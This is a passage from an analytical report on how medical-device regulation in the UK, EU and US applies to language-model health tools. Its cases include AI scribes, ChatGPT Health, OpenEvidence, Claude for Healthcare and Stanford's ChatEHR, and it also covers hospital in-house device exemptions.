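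Using an individual's medical data changes what the software does, so it is a better sign that the product's purpose has changed, though the setting still matters. Participants regarded a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps a day as lifestyle advice for most people but possibly medical advice for a patient on obesity medication.

It matters whether a clinician or a lay user receives the output, and whether that person decides what to do next. These criteria resemble the US exemption for decision support and have the same weakness, because a person can formally make the decision but in practice follow the software.

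Participants felt that definitive wording such as "You have this disease" would probably make a language model's output a device function, whereas "You may have this disease" would not, because it leaves the decision to the user.

That last test is the weakest. A patient with chest pain who reads "you may be having a heart attack" will go to hospital just as quickly as one who reads "you are having a heart attack", and one who reads "you may just have indigestion" might stay at home. Much of diagnosis is also a matter of probability. Every entry on the imaginary hospital's list of possible diagnoses is something the patient may have, yet EU guidance would still probably put that tool in class IIb. The test also conflicts with the principle that an indicative diagnosis can be enough for lay users.

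A supplier could satisfy this rule by instructing the model to put "may" in every answer. The model would use the same data and make the same mistakes, but the company would no longer have to produce evidence about them. Decisive language probably does discourage some users from thinking for themselves, so wording deserves some weight. But a hedge is informative only if it marks the answers that are more likely to be wrong, and this rule would encourage suppliers to add one to every answer.

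The participants partly abandoned the test themselves. They treated wording and disclaimers as important signals when they discussed intended purpose in the abstract. But when they considered concrete products, the MHRA programme report says, they relied far more on what the product did and how people would use it.

Their argument about disclaimers was stronger. A disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" does not stop a model from interpreting a blood test, and a user who has asked for an interpretation will probably ignore it. Participants concluded that a product's actual functions and risks should ultimately decide whether it is a device. This goes further than UK law, which relies on the purpose the manufacturer declares. Promotional material counts as part of that declaration, and participants warned companies against names like "Clinical Companion" for non-clinical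 tools.

### Guardrails and unregulated chatbots

If disclaimers are too weak, a manufacturer can build limits into the software, such as restricting answers to approved topics, blocking diagnoses, or referring users to a professional when a question suggests danger. Participants favoured such guardrails but saw a conflict, because a patient whose regulated app does not explain a blood test can paste the result into a general-purpose model, which may have no comparable limits or declared medical purpose. Restrictions that make the regulated product safer could therefore lead patients to less controlled advice.

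Some people already use the alternative. The UK government (2025) cites a survey in which just under one in ten people named chatbots based on language models as the source they use most often for health and care. The survey does not show that guardrails led them to chatbots, and the workshop produced no evidence on how many users would switch. The TORTUS results suggest that the conflict may be milder for clinicians using a documentation tool, since few seemed to ask it for anything it was supposed to refuse.

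Participants strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, but did not explain who would enforce this. Products that are not medical devices are outside the MHRA's remit, and a ban would also have to separate medical advice from general health information, which the workshop had just failed to do in the case of iron. For products near the boundary, participants suggested a more modest measure, a "Disqualification Statement" in which the maker explains why its product is not a device and how it prevents new functions from gradually being added. The MHRA could not enforce that either, but a hospital could ask for one before signing a contract.

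### NHS England's rules for note-taking tools

Hospitals in England also have to follow the health service's own rules. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, NHS England's 2025 guidance treated a tool that produced anything beyond a verbatim transcript as a medical device if professionals used the output for a medical purpose. Adding the output to the patient's record could be enough to meet this condition. A hospital had to appoint a clinical safety officer to oversee the tool's introduction and identify its risks.

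By contrast, the MHRA's July guidance exempts summaries of consultations. On the same day, NHS England sent hospitals and other organisations a letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, which tells them to pay close attention to what their chosen product can do and to make sure it has any device certification it needs. A hospital therefore has to notice when an update adds a function that needs a certificate.

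NHS England also keeps a registry of suppliers. According to *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, suppliers generally need device registration to be listed. A note-taking tool that the regulator no longer counts as a device may therefore still need device registration for its supplier to be listed. Purchasing rules could be stricter than device law, although class I registration rests on the supplier's own declaration.

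There appear to be no published figures on how many hospitals have appointed a safety officer for these tools or checked their certification, so it is hard to tell how closely hospitals follow the rules.

The industry association techUK supported the July guidance in *Ambient voice technology regulation*, arguing that most of these products are administrative and do not make clinical decisions. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that regulators could treat similar technologies differently depending on how companies market them, and that responsibility would fall heavily on individual clinicians and hospitals. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reported dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who said that doctors would have to judge the accuracy of products they had no training to assess.

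The Airlock's own findings partly support the doctors' objection. The exemption for suggested codes assumes that a clinician reviews them, and TORTUS relies on review for every note. Workshop participants said that clinicians check less as a tool proves more accurate. Even with both safeguards on, about 98.9 per cent of passages in the real notes were supported, leaving roughly one in 90 unsupported. Clinicians told the Airlock's expert committee that they could not guarantee transcription accuracy above 99 per cent themselves. The committee's members therefore preferred a measure that combines how often errors occur with how serious they are, since a wrong allergy matters more than a wrong job title.

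### Recommendations by December 2026

The Airlock's programme report recommends that the MHRA update its guidance on software and intended purpose, and make clear that manufacturers must keep a product within its purpose for as long as it is in use. It says manufacturers should show what a product does through example outputs and typical user journeys. It also suggests that the agency consider publishing purpose statements alongside device registrations. Nobody currently verifies these statements when a class I device enters the market, but publishing them would at least let a hospital compare a supplier's declaration with its sales presentation.

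A larger review followed in September, when MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) set out the proposals of an independent commission of clinicians, technologists and regulators. The agency had set up the commission a year earlier. As HTN reported, the commission found that many AI products are self-declared as class I, which leaves their risks and benefits poorly understood, and that some may need more oversight before use. It recommended a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system that addresses the known limits of self-declaration. Either change could affect how TORTUS and the tools exempted by the July guidance are regulated.

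The commission also wants continuous monitoring of AI devices in use, a way for the public to search for safety information about them, and stronger enforcement powers, including fines. In October the government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* (2026), and the Airlock's third phase began. Accepting the recommendations did not by itself change the law.

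MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes a proposal to use new models under close supervision at first and authorise them more fully as evidence of their safety accumulates. It compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. The early users could be hospitals that can show they are ready for AI, and the commission wants the health departments to develop a self-assessment toolkit for hospitals. A hospital's readiness would then help determine whether it could use a product that the regulator had not yet fully authorised.

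## General-purpose models sold without a medical purpose

A supervised introduction like the one the British commission proposes requires a manufacturer to present its product to the regulator as a medical device. Doctors and patients consult the best-known language models about illness, but the companies behind these models do not present them as medical devices. They sell them as general-purpose models, state that they are not for diagnosis or treatment, and make users responsible for any medical use.

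### An experiment with the FDA's device criteria

In March 2025, Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter published *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output* in *npj Digital Medicine*. They tested whether two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, would give the kind of advice that the FDA regulates, even when told not to. Both models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

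Weissman explained the method in an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers wrote inputs in which a clinician describes a case, asks for advice, and asks again as the patient's condition changes. They gave the models one or more examples of answers that would keep software outside device law under the FDA's guidance on decision support. A model can give different answers to the same text, so they ran every combination of inputs five times and calculated the proportion of answers that met certain criteria.

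In a wide range of clinical settings, especially emergencies, the models gave advice that would have qualified them as devices. For a probable cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. Both also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which takes training.

The emergency result partly reflects how the answers were scored. The FDA treats decision support for time-critical situations as a device function whether the advice is good or bad, so advice to call an ambulance could count as device-like just as a dangerous drug dose would. The guidance in force at the time also treated any single specific recommendation as a device function, a position the FDA has since relaxed. Some answers might therefore score differently today, though probably not those about emergencies.

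The experiment also could not show that GPT-4 or Llama-3 was legally a device, because US law considers what the maker intends. Penn LDI wrote only that such tools would probably meet the device criteria if companies marketed them for clinical decisions. The experiment did show that examples of permitted answers were not enough to keep these two models within the limits. No later study appears to have repeated the experiment with current models. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, a related paper from 2026, evaluates when models add a disclaimer or refer the user to medical care.

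### Declared purpose in European law

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show how much a product's status as a medical device depends on its manufacturer's intention. Both concerned the directive that preceded the current device regulation.

The Dutch company BioSemi sold a system that records electrical activity in the brain. A German competitor, Brain Products, sued to stop the sales because the system had no CE mark as a medical device. BioSemi answered that it did not intend the system for medical use. In *Brain Products* (2012), the court held that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The system was therefore not a medical device merely because a buyer might use the recordings to look for epilepsy.

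*Snitem* (2017) concerned Philips software for intensive care and anaesthesia. One function compared a patient's data with the drugs a doctor planned to prescribe, and warned of contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. The court held that this function had a medical purpose, even though the software did not act on the patient's body. It contrasted the function with software that only stores records or repeats the contraindications in a drug maker's instructions. If a program has several modules, only those with a medical purpose need the CE mark.

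A language model can do much the same as the Philips software if a doctor pastes in a drug chart. Under *Brain Products*, this ability alone does not make the model a device. Philips openly sold its function for prescribing, so the court in *Snitem* did not have to decide what happens when a company builds such a function but disclaims any medical use. Promotional material also counts towards the intended purpose, so a supplier that advertised safer prescribing could hardly rely on a disclaimer in its terms.

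### Knowledge of medical use in US law

The FDA can look beyond the manufacturer's declaration. Under its rule on intended use, 21 CFR 801.4, the evidence can include the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose that appears in neither its labeling nor its advertising.

The FDA revised its intended-use rule in 2021 so that an authorised device does not acquire a new intended use solely because its manufacturer knows that health professionals use it for another purpose. Doctors may lawfully use an authorised device for an unapproved purpose, and the manufacturer will often hear about it. If knowledge were enough, customers could put the manufacturer in breach of the law, and the manufacturer would have a reason not to find out how they used its product.

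This protection applies to devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted from 510(k) review. It does not cover a chatbot that has never been a device, so the FDA could cite a company's knowledge of medical use as evidence of intent. But a case based on knowledge alone would be weak. Makers of kitchen scales also know that some kidney patients use their products to follow a prescribed diet. The FDA would have a stronger case if the company had also designed or promoted the chatbot for medical decisions.

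### OpenAI's products for patients and clinicians

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), users can connect their medical records and wellness apps, then get explanations of recent test results, help preparing for appointments, and advice on diet and exercise. One sample question is "How's my cholesterol trending?" OpenAI says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". At launch, people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could not use it.

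More than 260 physicians had given feedback on the model's answers over 600,000 times. Their feedback shaped, among other things, how urgently the model encourages users to see a clinician. OpenAI also evaluates the model on HealthBench, a test that scores answers against criteria written by physicians. This work is evidence that the model is ready for health conversations in general, but it was not a device assessment. Nobody had declared which conditions and patients the product was for, so a reviewer could not tell which errors to count.

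ChatGPT for Clinicians followed on 22 April, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Treats Healthcare With New ChatGPT for Clinicians* reported. It is free for verified doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, describes the product as support for clinical work "at the time of care". Its list of common uses includes "reasoning through differentials", which means considering the possible diagnoses for a patient. Answers to clinical questions cite medical sources, and clinicians remain responsible for all decisions.

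OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, state that the company does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any illness. But reasoning through differentials seems to have no purpose other than diagnosis. The imaginary hospital's list of possible diagnoses serves the same purpose.

The terms contain special conditions for ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version that hospitals and other organisations can give to their staff. Users must not have it analyse medical images, heart traces or genomic sequences, and must exercise independent judgement "without relying primarily or solely on the output". These conditions closely follow two of the four criteria for the US decision-support exemption.

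OpenAI therefore seems to have two legal defences. It can argue that its products have no medical purpose and, if the FDA disagrees, that the exemption covers the version for hospitals. The second defence is incomplete because the special conditions do not exclude urgent decisions, which the FDA considers outside the exemption. Telling doctors in a contract to use their own judgement also does not show that they can review the basis for an answer.

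Other documents shift responsibility to customers. OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* disclaims liability for any diagnosis or treatment a patient receives. CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice* reports that in October 2025 the company clarified in its usage policy that people may not use ChatGPT for tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". OpenAI told the broadcaster that this was not a new change to its terms. About ten weeks later, OpenAI announced a product that uses people's own records to answer their health questions.

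### OpenEvidence and Claude for Healthcare

OpenEvidence, a US company, makes a question-answering tool for health professionals. The tool is limited to medicine but covers nearly all of it. In Apple's app store, OpenEvidence labels it "Clinical Decision Support" and promises answers "at the point of care" across 160 specialties and more than 1,000 diseases. OpenEvidence's *Terms of Use* (2025) describe the same service as educational and "in no way intended to serve as a diagnostic service". They also allow people to use the content only as their own healthcare provider prescribes, even though the tool is made for health professionals.

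In the United States, this product could qualify for the exemption when the doctor has time to read the cited papers. In the EU, which has no such exemption, it would probably need a notified body. OpenEvidence has left the EU and the United Kingdom. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* dates the first report to 28 April 2026 and links the decision to the AI Act. The company's notice, reproduced in HLRNet's *OpenEvidence* (2026), cites "mounting regulatory uncertainty" and names the AI Act "among other rules". Device law may have been the more immediate obstacle, because Rule 11 already applies and the AI Act's high-risk duties for devices do not yet. This is a guess, since the notice does not mention device law specifically.

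Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare a few days after ChatGPT Health appeared. Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026) reported a partnership with HealthEx, a start-up that lets people connect their medical records to the Claude chatbot. Anthropic's examples for organisations are mainly administrative. According to Help Net Security's *Claude connects to more healthcare data under security oversight*, they include insurance authorisations, claims appeals, and sorting patients' messages and referrals, with a person reviewing the drafts.

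Sorting messages can involve clinical judgement. Placing a patient's message about chest tightness low in the queue could delay treatment for a heart attack. The hospital's emergency ranking carries the same risk, and the FDA would probably regard that ranking as a device function.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that Claude can make mistakes and should not replace qualified medical advice. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* does not ban any industry outright but sets special requirements for high-risk uses. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a third-party summary of the version effective 12 November 2026, lists review by a qualified person and disclosure of the AI's role among the requirements for medical recommendations.

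Anthropic's *Usage policy update* had earlier clarified that the high-risk requirements apply only when the model's output reaches consumers, not to interactions between businesses. If that limit still holds, a ranking of patients that only hospital staff see might not need the review. A patient whose place in the queue depends on the model would then lack the protection given to someone who asks a consumer app about a rash.

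The law firm Epstein Becker Green, in *Health Care Without the Hospital*, advises buyers to read such contracts carefully because OpenAI and Anthropic disclaim liability for the accuracy of health-related answers. These clauses help determine whether the company or its customer pays for a mistake, but not whether a product is a device. The table gives the likely position if a regulator found that a product had a medical purpose despite its disclaimers.

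| Product | Users | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | The public | Probably a device, because the exemption does not cover software for patients | Device; not available there at launch |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | Individual clinicians | Possibly exempt, except for images and urgent decisions | Device; US only at launch |
| OpenEvidence | Health professionals | Possibly exempt, with the same exceptions | Device; withdrawn in 2026 |
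| Claude for Healthcare | Organisations and some US consumers | Depends on the task and the user | Depends on the task |

### What regulators have done

FDA staff wrote in 2024 that companies do not generally intend foundation models for use as medical devices, but that a developer that adapts one for a particular application may create a device. The staff acknowledged that the agency may struggle to assign a risk class to a generative product whose intended use has no clear limits.

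As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have publicly classified any of these products or taken enforcement action against their makers under device law. Two days after ChatGPT Health launched, McCarty (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* that generative AI had largely escaped the agency's oversight, but that professional use of the new product could change that.

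In its discussion paper of August 2026, the FDA asked how it should assess the risks of generative devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. It proposed to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported this approach, but added that "device" should not include software functions outside the statutory definition. This is a fair reading of the law, and it means that even a good risk scale would not apply to a chatbot whose maker successfully denies any medical purpose.

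Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the FDA need not accept such a denial. In their view, the intended use of ChatGPT Health already includes referral and diagnosis from symptoms, and OpenAI has no real safeguards against large-scale use for other purposes. They want the FDA to be required to intervene.

This argument is partly convincing. OpenAI built the connection to medical records and worked with physicians on how urgently the model should send people to a clinician, which suggests it designed the product for medical decisions. The argument about other uses is weaker, because it depends on what users may do rather than on what OpenAI offers. A court might also accept that explaining a cholesterol result is education.

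### Common medical use without a declared purpose

OpenAI reported in January that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. Among physicians, 72 per cent used AI in practice in 2026, often through consumer tools, according to *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, an article from that year mainly about privacy. The article also notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini do not have a CE mark as medical devices.

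Device law gives no particular weight to the number of users. Heart software used by 50 cardiologists needs a technical file if its maker declares a medical purpose, while a chatbot that millions of patients consult may need none. If the chatbot wrongly tells someone to stop taking a blood thinner, its maker has no duty as a device manufacturer to investigate the incident or look for similar ones. Patients with few alternatives may be most exposed. The 2026 study of disclaimers cites a survey in which people without regular primary care were particularly likely to ask chatbots for medical advice.

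Regulators could reduce this problem without new legislation by giving more weight to how a product is designed and promoted. They would then have to decide how much medical use a company must encourage before its product has a medical purpose.

### One model for many purposes

Suppose OpenAI or Anthropic did declare every common clinical use of its model. The company would then have to show that the model works for each one, and would need to repeat at least some of the tests whenever it released a new version. An illustrative calculation gives a sense of the work involved. If there are 30 clinical uses, reviewers check 1,000 cases for each, and the company releases four versions a year:

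30 uses × 1,000 cases × 4 versions = 120,000 reviewed cases a year

At ten minutes per case, this would take 20,000 hours, about the annual working time of 12 doctors. A large technology company could easily afford that, but a small developer or a single hospital might not be able to.

A thousand cases per use is also a modest sample. If the model makes a serious error in 1 per cent of cases, reviewers would expect to find about ten errors, and their estimate of the error rate could plausibly range from 0.4 to 1.6 per cent. For a tool that covers 1,000 diseases, the same sample would average one case per disease.

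The company could reduce the work by reusing cases and letting software grade the answers. But Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025) note in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* that evaluators often have to judge long answers subjectively, and that a model may answer the same question differently even at its least random setting. They expect evaluation to be easier for applications with a narrow clinical use. *Walking backward to ensure risk management of large language models in medicine* discusses how a company that adapts a general-purpose model to one medical task can support its claims about safety and performance under EU law.

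A narrow purpose makes testing manageable, as it did for UpDoc. But it also removes the main attraction of a general-purpose model, which is that a doctor can ask it about kidney failure and then about a rash.

### Purposes that the user sets

A user can give a language model an entirely new function with one sentence. This seldom happens with a conventional device, even when it is misused. A ward doctor might ask the hospital's model to shorten a discharge letter and then, in the same window, to name the most likely cause of the patient's fever. The software is the same for both tasks, and the supplier has declared neither as its purpose.

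Users of ChatGPT for Clinicians can also save such instructions in custom versions, which OpenAI calls GPTs. A doctor could set one up to list diagnoses for every new patient and share it with colleagues. Under OpenAI's service terms, as between OpenAI and the person who builds a GPT, the builder is solely responsible for its configuration and for output based on it. This contractual rule does not decide who the manufacturer is under device law, but it does show that OpenAI expects its users to make new tools.

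There may be no one who can oversee every purpose for which a general-purpose model is used. The supplier may not know what its customers have asked the model, and Ong and colleagues point out that regulators cannot track "off-label" use of language models, meaning use for unapproved conditions or patients. A hospital could log requests and look for unexpected clinical uses, but it would find them only after staff had received the answers.

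### From information to instruction

A conversation can also acquire a medical purpose gradually, without any clear request for a diagnosis or treatment. A patient with heart failure might start with a textbook question, such as what potassium does in the body. The patient then asks whether a result of 5.9 is high, and mentions taking spironolactone, a drug that can raise potassium. Finally, the patient asks whether to skip tonight's tablet. The model now faces a treatment decision, and either answer could be dangerous if it is wrong for that patient.

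None of the questions is an obvious misuse, and each follows from the one before. TORTUS could move towards diagnosis if its maker added functions, but here the software stays the same. Weissman and colleagues also used cases that developed over time, although their experiment did not involve patients asking for themselves.

Weissman suggested to Penn LDI that developers could find better ways to keep a model within its authorised use, as they already restrict answers that infringe copyright or contain dangerous information. Developers would have to test such controls over whole conversations, because a filter that examines each question separately could miss a shift towards unauthorised use. The controls might also block urgent help. For example, someone whose neighbour has collapsed needs to be told to start chest compressions, but a control that blocks instructions might withhold that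 advice.

### Whether chatbots need device approval

Stephen Gilbert, professor of medical device regulatory science at TU Dresden, has long argued for stricter control. In an early statement to MEDICA, a medical trade fair, he called chatbots "unsafe tools when it comes to medical advice" because nobody could be sure of the quality or consistency of their clinical information. Models have improved greatly since then, so the statement is poor evidence about current accuracy. The legal argument does not depend on that statement, because even accurate medical software must meet device law.

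Gilbert and Oscar Freyer, also of TU Dresden, have since made that argument with colleagues. In their paper with Ong and colleagues, they wrote that developers were releasing unapproved applications to the public that met the EU and US definitions of a medical device. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to chatbots that behave like therapists and cites documented harms, including suicides. *A future role for health applications of large language models*, a review listed by TU Dresden, argues that the technology's future in medicine depends on regulators enforcing safety standards.

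One argument for requiring approval is that products with the same medical function should meet the same standard. The product Prof. Valmed obtained a class IIb certificate for helping doctors choose diagnoses and treatments. A general-purpose model can answer the same questions without a certificate, so the company that honestly declares a medical purpose has higher costs. Approval would also make someone responsible for collecting reports of harm.

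People who oppose device rules for general-purpose models can compare them to a medical textbook or a search engine, which provide medical information and influence decisions but don't need approval as devices. OpenAI similarly described ChatGPT to CTV News as a resource that helps people understand health information. Weissman, too, compared a model's answer to "What is pneumonia?" with a Wikipedia article. *Snitem* gives the comparison some support, because the court excluded software that only repeats a drug maker's list of contraindications from device rules.

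Comparing a language model to a textbook is sound for general questions, but not when a patient enters a potassium result and a list of medicines and receives a recommendation. Every reader of a textbook gets the same text and has to work out how it applies, whereas a language model can do that itself, as the Philips software did. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, likewise describes a shift from regarding these models as health textbooks to regarding them as tools that may influence clinical decisions.

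Supporters of the textbook view can reply that search engines now write personal answers too, and that the law has never treated every influence on a medical decision as a device. They can also argue that approval is impractical for a product with no fixed purpose. Weissman has suggested a new kind of authorisation for "generalized" decision support, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to ensure safety across so many uses.

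Current law supports the claim that some chatbots need approval, but not that all do. For example, *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* says it is likely illegal to offer chatbots on the EU market that claim to give patients medical advice. That conclusion depends on what the maker claims, so it does not cover a general assistant whose maker makes no such claim.

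Regulators could still act against part of a product. US law treats software functions separately, and *Snitem* did the same for software modules. ChatGPT Health is a separate space with its own data connections and advertised uses, so the FDA could assess it without treating the rest of ChatGPT as a device.

This approach would not help with the imaginary hospital's model, which the supplier sells only as an assistant for office and professional work. It has no health module for a regulator to examine. The hospital's staff wrote the instructions to list diagnoses and rank emergency patients, so any medical purpose those functions have came from the hospital.

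## Hospitals that build or adapt their own tools

Stanford Medicine, a university health system in California, has done what the imaginary hospital does, but on a large scale. Its staff built ChatEHR, which connects general-purpose models from outside companies to patients' records. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026), the builders describe the system in unusual detail, including its errors.

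### What ChatEHR does

In January 2024, Stanford gave its staff a secure web application for using language models with patient data. Staff had to copy and paste from the record, which limited its use. ChatEHR works inside the electronic record instead. A clinician chooses a time range and the kinds of data to include, then types a question, such as whether the patient has had chemotherapy recently. The software assembles the record and sends it to a suitable model, splitting it into pieces if it is too long. The model has standing instructions to use only facts from that patient's record and to explain when the record doesn't contain the answer.

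Stanford also runs seven "automations", which apply fixed instructions to a defined group of patients. One screens 600 charts to find the 10 to 40 patients who may be eligible for inpatient hospice care, according to *ChatEHR*, a page by Shah Lab, the research group behind the tool. Others look for surgical infections, sort referrals or check billing accounts.

Stanford opened the chat tool to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025. By July 2026, more than 3,400 active users had held over 150,000 sessions. Summaries were the most common request in the first three months, at about 30 per cent of queries.

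One pathologist could not identify a tumour after almost 70 laboratory stains. ChatEHR only retrieved an earlier diagnosis by another institution from the patient's record, but this led to a definite diagnosis.

### Approval and testing

Since 2023, Stanford has had an internal procedure for proposing, evaluating and monitoring AI tools. Each tool gets a risk tier and is assessed for fairness, usefulness and reliability, and some tools also undergo an ethics assessment. The ChatEHR team presented its pilot results to Stanford's executives in August 2025 and received permission to offer the chat tool across the organisation.

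The executives approved the chat tool as a whole. They could not have approved each use in advance, because staff later made requests that the team's software sorted into 849 groups of tasks. The automations are easier to control. For each new one, the team collects patient records with answers that clinicians have checked, tests the automation on them, and repeats the test whenever the underlying model changes.

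In two early pilots, the results depended heavily on the task. About two-thirds of the summaries prepared before visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only one in eight summaries of nurses' shifts was usable.

The team compared three versions of the chat tool's standing instructions on 50 questions about 10 patients' records, and a physician scored the answers. The questions covered diagnostic reasoning and treatment planning, so the team evidently expected clinicians to ask for more than facts from the record. The pilot then grew from 15 users to about 150, and the team measured errors in the summaries users received.

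### Errors in the summaries

The team split each summary into passages and retrieved the most similar parts of the patient's record. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged whether the record supported each passage. The team counted claims with no basis in the record as hallucinations and claims that contradicted it as inaccuracies.

| | Pilot, July 2025 | After launch, September to December 2025 |
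|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with no more than one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

Stanford therefore launched the tool after a pilot in which summaries contained an average of two or three unsupported claims. Typical errors concerned the order of events, laboratory values, who had done what, and the purpose of a set of tests. Naming the wrong author of a note may be harmless, but reporting a potassium result of 3.5 as 5.0 could change a patient's treatment. The judging model also rated the worst harm each summary could cause, but the published results leave out those ratings.

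These counts are rough because an automated judge can reject a claim that the record supports. The method also does not measure omissions, so a summary that left out a penicillin allergy could score perfectly.

User feedback does not fill the gap. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied what appears to be the same tool and found that users had rated only 1.6 per cent of interactions (1,196 of 74,729). Junior doctors used the tool often but seldom left a rating.

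A narrower tool may do better. Another Stanford team built one that drafts hospital discharge summaries. *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (Stanford University, 2026) reports that errors were rare in a small pilot. Physicians reported much less burnout, although the tool saved them only a modest amount of time.

Stanford requires ChatEHR users to watch a training video that stresses they must verify answers before relying on them. When Shah and colleagues wrote their paper, the tool did not yet provide links from each fact to its place in the record, a feature that would make checking easier. They warn that users may check less as they get used to the tool.

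An error in an AI-written note could harm a patient if no one catches it. Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, described a patient who had serious side effects from the drug tacrolimus. The decision was to stop the drug, but the AI note-taking tool wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

### Whether US device law covers a hospital's own software

Shah and colleagues do not discuss ChatEHR's status under device law. Its summaries would probably qualify for the US decision-support exemption, but its answer to a request for the most likely diagnosis might not. If a function falls outside the exemption, it is unclear whether the FDA would treat the hospital as a manufacturer.

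The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars the FDA from interfering when a practitioner prescribes or administers a legally marketed device to a patient for any condition. This protects a cardiologist who uses FDA-cleared heart software on a kind of patient its labelling does not mention, but it does not clearly protect a hospital that creates a new device, because nobody has legally marketed that device.

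Another rule, closer to the hospital's situation, exempts licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice. In its guidance on medical apps, the FDA similarly treats a doctor who shares an app with colleagues in a group practice. A doctor who writes instructions for listing diagnoses and gives them to two partners would probably be covered. A health system with thousands of users is much less certain to count as one practice.

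There are precedents for and against applying device rules to tools that hospitals build or adapt. In 2000 the FDA announced that hospitals that clean and reuse single-use devices would have to meet the same requirements as the original manufacturers. But in March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that treated laboratories' own tests as devices, reasoning that such tests are professional services. A hospital could argue the same about a language-model tool that its staff run for their own patients. The comparison is imperfect because Congress has specifically addressed software functions in device law.

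The FDA does not appear to have taken public action against any hospital over a language-model tool built in-house. In practice, a hospital like Stanford decides for itself what evidence is enough.

### The European exemption for in-house devices

EU law is clearer about the hospital's role. Under Article 5 of the Medical Devices Regulation, a device that a hospital makes and uses itself counts as having been put into service, so device law applies even without a sale. Article 5(5) then exempts the hospital from most of the requirements, including the CE mark and review by a notified body. The main conditions are:

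- The hospital does not transfer the device to another legal entity.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
- It justifies in writing why no equivalent device on the market meets the specific needs of its patients at the appropriate level of performance.
- It documents the design, performance and intended purpose, and gives the national authority information on request.
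- It publishes a declaration about the device and its compliance with the general safety and performance requirements.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.

The exemption does not cover production on an industrial scale. National authorities can inspect the hospital and restrict particular types of in-house device.

The condition about equivalent devices becomes harder to meet as companies certify more language-model tools. The imaginary hospital would now have to explain why Prof. Valmed does not meet its patients' needs before it could use its own model to list diagnoses. A lower price would probably not be enough. An open-ended chat tool would also be difficult to document. A hospital can describe the purpose of one automation that looks for surgical infections and test it, but it could hardly do the same for 849 groups of tasks.

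### When a hospital changes a product's purpose

Under Article 16 of the same regulation, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing medical device, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance, takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital that set up Prof. Valmed to rank emergency patients would take on these obligations.

Article 16 does not literally apply to the imaginary hospital's office assistant, because the assistant was never a device. When the hospital gives the model a medical purpose, it creates a device and must then either meet the conditions for in-house devices or go through the full procedure.

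Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a hospital that changes an AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk counts as its provider, the party with the main legal duties. This rule explicitly covers general-purpose systems. The original supplier must cooperate and share the necessary information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the hospital could have to fulfil the provider's duties without the information it needs.

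Device law does not make in-house devices high-risk, so Article 25 would probably not apply to the record summary or the list of diagnoses. It would apply to the emergency ranking, which is on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses.

| What a European hospital does | Its likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Uses a certified tool for its declared purpose | User of the device |
| Gives a certified tool a new medical purpose | Takes on the manufacturer's duties under Article 16 |
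| Sets up an office assistant to list diagnoses for its own staff | Maker of an in-house device; exempt from most rules if it meets the conditions |
| Gives that tool to a hospital that is a separate legal entity | Loses the exemption; needs a notified body for a class IIb device |
| Sets up an office assistant to rank emergency patients | Maker of an in-house device and provider of a high-risk AI system |

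### Controls outside device law

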